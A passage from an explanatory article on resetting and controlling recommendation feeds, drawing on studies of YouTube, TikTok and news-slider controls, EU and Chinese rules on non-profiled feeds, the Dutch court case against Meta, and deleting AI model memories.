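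| Editing stated interests | The topics or weights in the user's settings | Interests the system infers from behaviour |
| Deleting history | The record of past views or searches | Followed accounts, and traits already inferred from the history |
| Resetting the profile | The starting point for new recommendations | Followed accounts, adverts and stored data |
| Choosing a feed without profiling | How the system selects and orders posts | The profile itself, which returns if the user switches back |

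Even a full reset can leave a lot in place. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced a test of a button that clears a user's recommendations in Explore, Reels and Feed. According to Fortune (2024), the reset does not delete the user's data from the app. Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, explains that it doesn't change whom users follow or which adverts they see, though Instagram lets them review the accounts they follow before resetting. Snapchat's reset covers most, but not all, of the signals it uses for personalisation.

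After a reset, users may still follow accounts they found because of their old profile. In the experiment on X, people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm, and a reset of this kind wouldn't have removed those follows.

Deleting a profile doesn't retrain the model either. In matrix factorisation, a user's past clicks helped set the numbers that describe each item, and those numbers stay the same when she deletes her profile. Her own influence on them is tiny, so this has little effect on her feed. The model also still links items that the same people tend to watch, which affects her feed more. If most people who watch one baking video go on to watch 50, a single click on a baking video after the reset can bring back much of what she cleared.

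### What a reset does to the feedback loop

In the two-topic feed, science is back at 86% ten rounds after a reset because the update rule hasn't changed. A user who reset her profile every ten rounds would see 68% science on average, but few people would keep that up. A lasting change requires a different rule, such as splitting 10% of posts evenly between the two topics, which held science at about 77%.

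A reset helps more when the user's needs have changed. Suppose science makes up 97% of the feed after 20 rounds, and the user's click rates for science and sport then swap. Without a reset, sport takes 20 rounds to get back to half the feed and another ten to reach 86%. With a reset, it reaches 86% in ten rounds.

A reset can also correct a wrong inference. In the earlier lock-in example, a user who preferred science saw only sport because of two unlucky clicks at the start, and further clicks could never correct this. Resetting her profile gives her another chance, although each new start has a 20% probability of going wrong in the same way.

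Resetting a profile does little to help users find rare evidence. A parent who clears her profile before choosing a car seat may get ten reviews selected without regard to her past interest in price and looks. If the system picks them at random, there is still only about a one in ten chance that they include a report of the jamming buckle.

### Buttons for rejecting a video

The best-known test of such controls is *Does this button work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla collected data from 22,722 volunteers who used its tool for studying YouTube. It ran a randomised experiment to compare four of YouTube's controls by how often the site later recommended videos similar to ones the volunteers had rejected.

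"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, and removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%. The dislike button prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. One user removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week, and three months later YouTube was still recommending videos about people who had eaten or drunk strange things.

Someone may reject one video and still be happy to watch another like it. But the results fit the volunteers' own accounts in Mozilla's survey of more than 2,700 people, where many described using trial and error with limited success. The channel button may have done best simply because similar videos often come from the same channel.

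A more recent test on TikTok found stronger effects. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok, then made copies of the account by sending the same viewing history from new accounts. Because the copies started out the same and could then behave differently, the researchers could separate the effect of a button from the effect of an account's past.

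The original accounts searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching only those on their topic. Their topic made up 38% to 45% of the 200. For accounts that skipped everything, the share was 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for fitness and sports betting.

In a first comparison on TikTok, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to account copies that kept watching them. The share was 16% for copies that skipped cooking videos and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The latter was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no interest in cooking. The button worked even though these copies watched each cooking video before pressing it. But users have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video.

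Kaplan and colleagues then ran the experiment five times for each topic. After rejecting the topic for 200 videos, some copies began watching it again while others kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse if the copy that resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic.

| Topic | "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
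|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse isn't always a fault, since someone who starts watching recipes again probably wants more of them. A relapse is more worrying for someone who is trying to stop gambling and watches a few betting videos one evening. Relapses may have been rarer after "Not Interested" partly because those accounts had fewer videos on the topic left to watch.

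The TikTok figures can't be compared directly with Mozilla's. The bots rejected every matching video they saw, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube in their own way. Real users are also less persistent than bots, and may find new interests that replace the old one.

No audit of TikTok's or Instagram's reset appears to have been published. Copied accounts would suit such an audit well because researchers could reset one copy, leave another alone, and compare both with a new account. Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to request an account's next videos without signalling whether the account had watched them, so the measurement wouldn't start to rebuild the profile.

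### Sliders for political news

*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) tested an interface that shows users what the system has inferred about them, which rejecting videos one at a time doesn't do. In late 2021, 102 American voters each used a political news recommender for about an hour.

The system had 40,000 articles on 11 topics, such as abortion and taxes. Each article had a political score from −2 (extreme liberal) to 2 (extreme conservative), based on AllSides' rating of its source. The system built each user's first profile from a questionnaire about their opinions and interests. Half of the participants could only vote articles up or down. The other half also had two sliders for each topic, one for how much of it they wanted to see and one for the political position of its articles. The sliders started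 at the current averages for the user's top 200 articles, so they showed users where the system had placed them.

The system ranked articles by

score = 0.4 × (predicted chance of an upvote) + 0.6 × (average match with the profile's topics and political positions)

Votes changed the first part and sliders changed the second. When a user moved a slider, the system searched for profile values that would give the top 200 articles the mix she had asked for.

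The researchers measured extremeness as the average distance of the top 200 articles from zero, on either side. It fell by 0.20 for people with sliders and by 0.08 for people without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the effect depended on how extreme people's first articles were. If they were moderately or very extreme, extremeness fell by about 0.4 with the sliders and by much less without them. Among people who started with the least extreme articles, it rose by 0.15 with the sliders and fell by 0.12 without them. Some people therefore seem to have used the extra control to move towards more partisan news.

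Political diversity, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.17 with the sliders and 0.16 without them. A selection of articles can become less extreme and less varied at the same time. For example, ten articles with two at each of the five political positions have an average extremeness of 1.2 and the maximum diversity of 1. If a user replaces them with ten mildly liberal articles, extremeness falls to 1 and diversity to 0.

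The sliders also gave people no way to ask for variety within a topic. A user who sets the taxes slider to the middle might want neutral articles or an even mix of left and right, and the slider position is the same for both. The paper suggests letting people ask for both sides of an issue, but warns that this would complicate the interface.

The sample was small, and the differences between the groups are less certain than they look. None of them meets the stricter significance threshold of 0.0125 that the paper gives to allow for repeated tests, although the fall in diversity within each group does.

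Seeing the profile did seem to inform people. Participants without sliders agreed that they had seen politically diverse articles, but agreed much less after the researchers showed them a chart of what they had been given. Those with sliders were more likely to say they had learned how news recommenders work, though they enjoyed the system less.

### How many people use the controls

The news study can't show how many people would use sliders unprompted, because the system took participants to them after every five articles. Interviews suggest that many people don't use the settings they already have. For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people, most of whom felt they had little control over their recommendations. Few had explored the settings. Some didn't expect them to help, and others couldn't find them or didn't know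 they existed. Nine instead tried to train the algorithm through their clicks, much like Ariela, the design student.

More people may use a chronological feed when it is easy to reach. On X, where it has its own tab, about a quarter of participants in the feed experiment were already using it. But they had volunteered for a study of social media, so the share among all users could be quite different.

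Regulators also lack good figures on how often people use recommendation settings, including the option to switch to a feed without profiling. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research into this. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) treats it as an open question whether people will use more control if they get it.

People who do use controls may not choose variety. When Twitter users picked the tweets they most wanted to see, they chose fewer from the other political side than the platform had shown them. But eight of Wu and colleagues' participants welcomed irrelevant recommendations as a break from repetitive feeds, and some wanted a mix, such as three-quarters familiar and one-quarter different.

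Wu and colleagues showed participants a mock-up of a TikTok-like app with a control called Adventure Content. Users set the share of random posts with a slider and can schedule them, for instance for an hour on weekend evenings. Another control, Disruption Content, adds posts that differ from the user's usual interests or beliefs, from one post in 50 up to every post. The designers left out feedback buttons for both kinds of post so that users' reactions wouldn't gradually remove the variety.

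Seven people said Adventure Content was the one feature they would keep, and seven chose saved modes for different moods or tasks. In the two-topic feed, a slider for random posts changes the update rule, so its effect should last longer than a reset's.

Participants also praised a setting that gives more weight to recent behaviour. One said she wouldn't want content based on what she did three months ago. The setting helps a profile keep up with changing tastes, but it could also speed up narrowing, because a profile with a shorter memory narrows faster, as in the two-topic feed.

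The mock-up had no working recommender, so it can show what people find appealing but not what they would end up seeing. All 19 participants were students or professionals, many in technology or design, who may be keener on settings than most people.

### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling for each recommender system. Under Article 27(3), platforms with several options must let users change their choice at any time, through a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from where the recommendations appear.

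The law does not require the non-profiled feed to be diverse or even chronological. A feed that showed everyone the most popular posts would also avoid profiling. Switching does not always widen what people see, either. On X, the chronological feed contained more news than the algorithmic one but showed Democrats fewer conservative posts.

A Dutch case has tested how easy it must be to switch off a personalised feed. Facebook and Instagram already had chronological feeds, but these were hard to find, and the apps went back to the personalised feed when the user closed them. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a national election. On 2 October, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled in the group's favour. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, explains that the court regarded the automatic return to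 the personalised feed as a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, because having to choose repeatedly wears people down.

The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice when they moved around the apps or reopened them. It gave the company two weeks, later extended to the end of the year, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta had argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. According to Fabbri, the company introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though around 4% of users still had the old design in mid-March.

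Meta appealed, but according to Bits of Freedom (2026), it dropped its substantive objections one working day before the hearing and contested only procedural points, such as whether the case was urgent. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reported that the appeals court upheld the ruling on 10 March. The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta seemed to be following all the court's orders while the Supreme Court case was still pending.

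The ruling covers only users in the Netherlands, but regulators elsewhere have taken up the issue. Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) announced in May that the Irish media regulator was examining whether the two platforms steer people away from feeds that don't use profiling. The regulator can impose fines of up to 6% of turnover. Meta told the Irish Examiner that it disagreed with any suggestion that it had broken the law, and pointed out that in 2023 it had announced an option without profiling. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has filed a complaint about YouTube under the same two articles.

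It is also disputed whether a platform may keep adding to a user's profile while the user has switched it off. The EU's board of data protection authorities (EDPB, 2025) said in draft guidance that platforms should stop collecting data for future recommendations during that time. It also said they should present the options with and without profiling equally when someone first uses the service. Meta objected that neither requirement appears in the DSA or in data protection law.

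Suppose someone uses the chronological feed for six months and then switches back to the personalised one. If the platform kept profiling her, the personalised feed will reflect everything she did in the meantime. If it stopped, the feed will rely on a profile six months out of date. A reset at that point would avoid both problems.

### User tags in China

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require services to offer users an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Services must also let users select or delete the tags in their profile that are used for recommendations.

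Deleting a tag works best when the recommender relies on tags. If it stores a user's tastes as a row of numbers, there may be no number that stands for sport alone. The system could also infer the deleted interest again from her next few clicks.

From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies ran a campaign against "information cocoons", a term close in meaning to filter bubbles. They told platforms to make recommendations more varied, stop pushing very similar content that encourages compulsive use, and not force people to choose interest tags. This puts part of the responsibility on platforms, so users who never open the settings could benefit too. But the 2022 provisions also require services to uphold "mainstream values", so recommendations could become more varied without including more dissenting views.

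### Deleting an assistant's memory

An AI assistant's memory is easier to edit than a profile stored as a row of numbers, because much of it is plain text. If a parent deletes the note "loves bright colours", the assistant can no longer add it to the prompt when she asks about car seats. But she has to find the note first, and she may not know the assistant saved it.

By 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users delete individual memories, clear all of them or switch memory off. Temporary chats neither used memories nor created new ones. Anthropic's Claude gained a similar memory feature in 2025. Users could pause it, which kept the stored memory but stopped Claude from using it, or reset it, which permanently deleted the stored memory.

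Deleting a memory may not delete the chat it came from. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats and might find the same detail there again, so OpenAI's help pages advised people who wanted to remove something fully to delete both the memory and the chat where they had mentioned it. If a company has already trained a model on the chat, deleting the chat won't remove its influence from the model's weights.

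A temporary chat is often the simplest way to get an answer that doesn't depend on the profile. It resembles the PRISK test's condition without personal context, where models gave about twice as many useful options as they did with a profile and memories. The user can then compare the answer with her usual one, but she loses whatever the memory would have added. A parent whose child has a nut allergy would have to mention it again, or the assistant might recommend a snack without warning her that it contains nuts.
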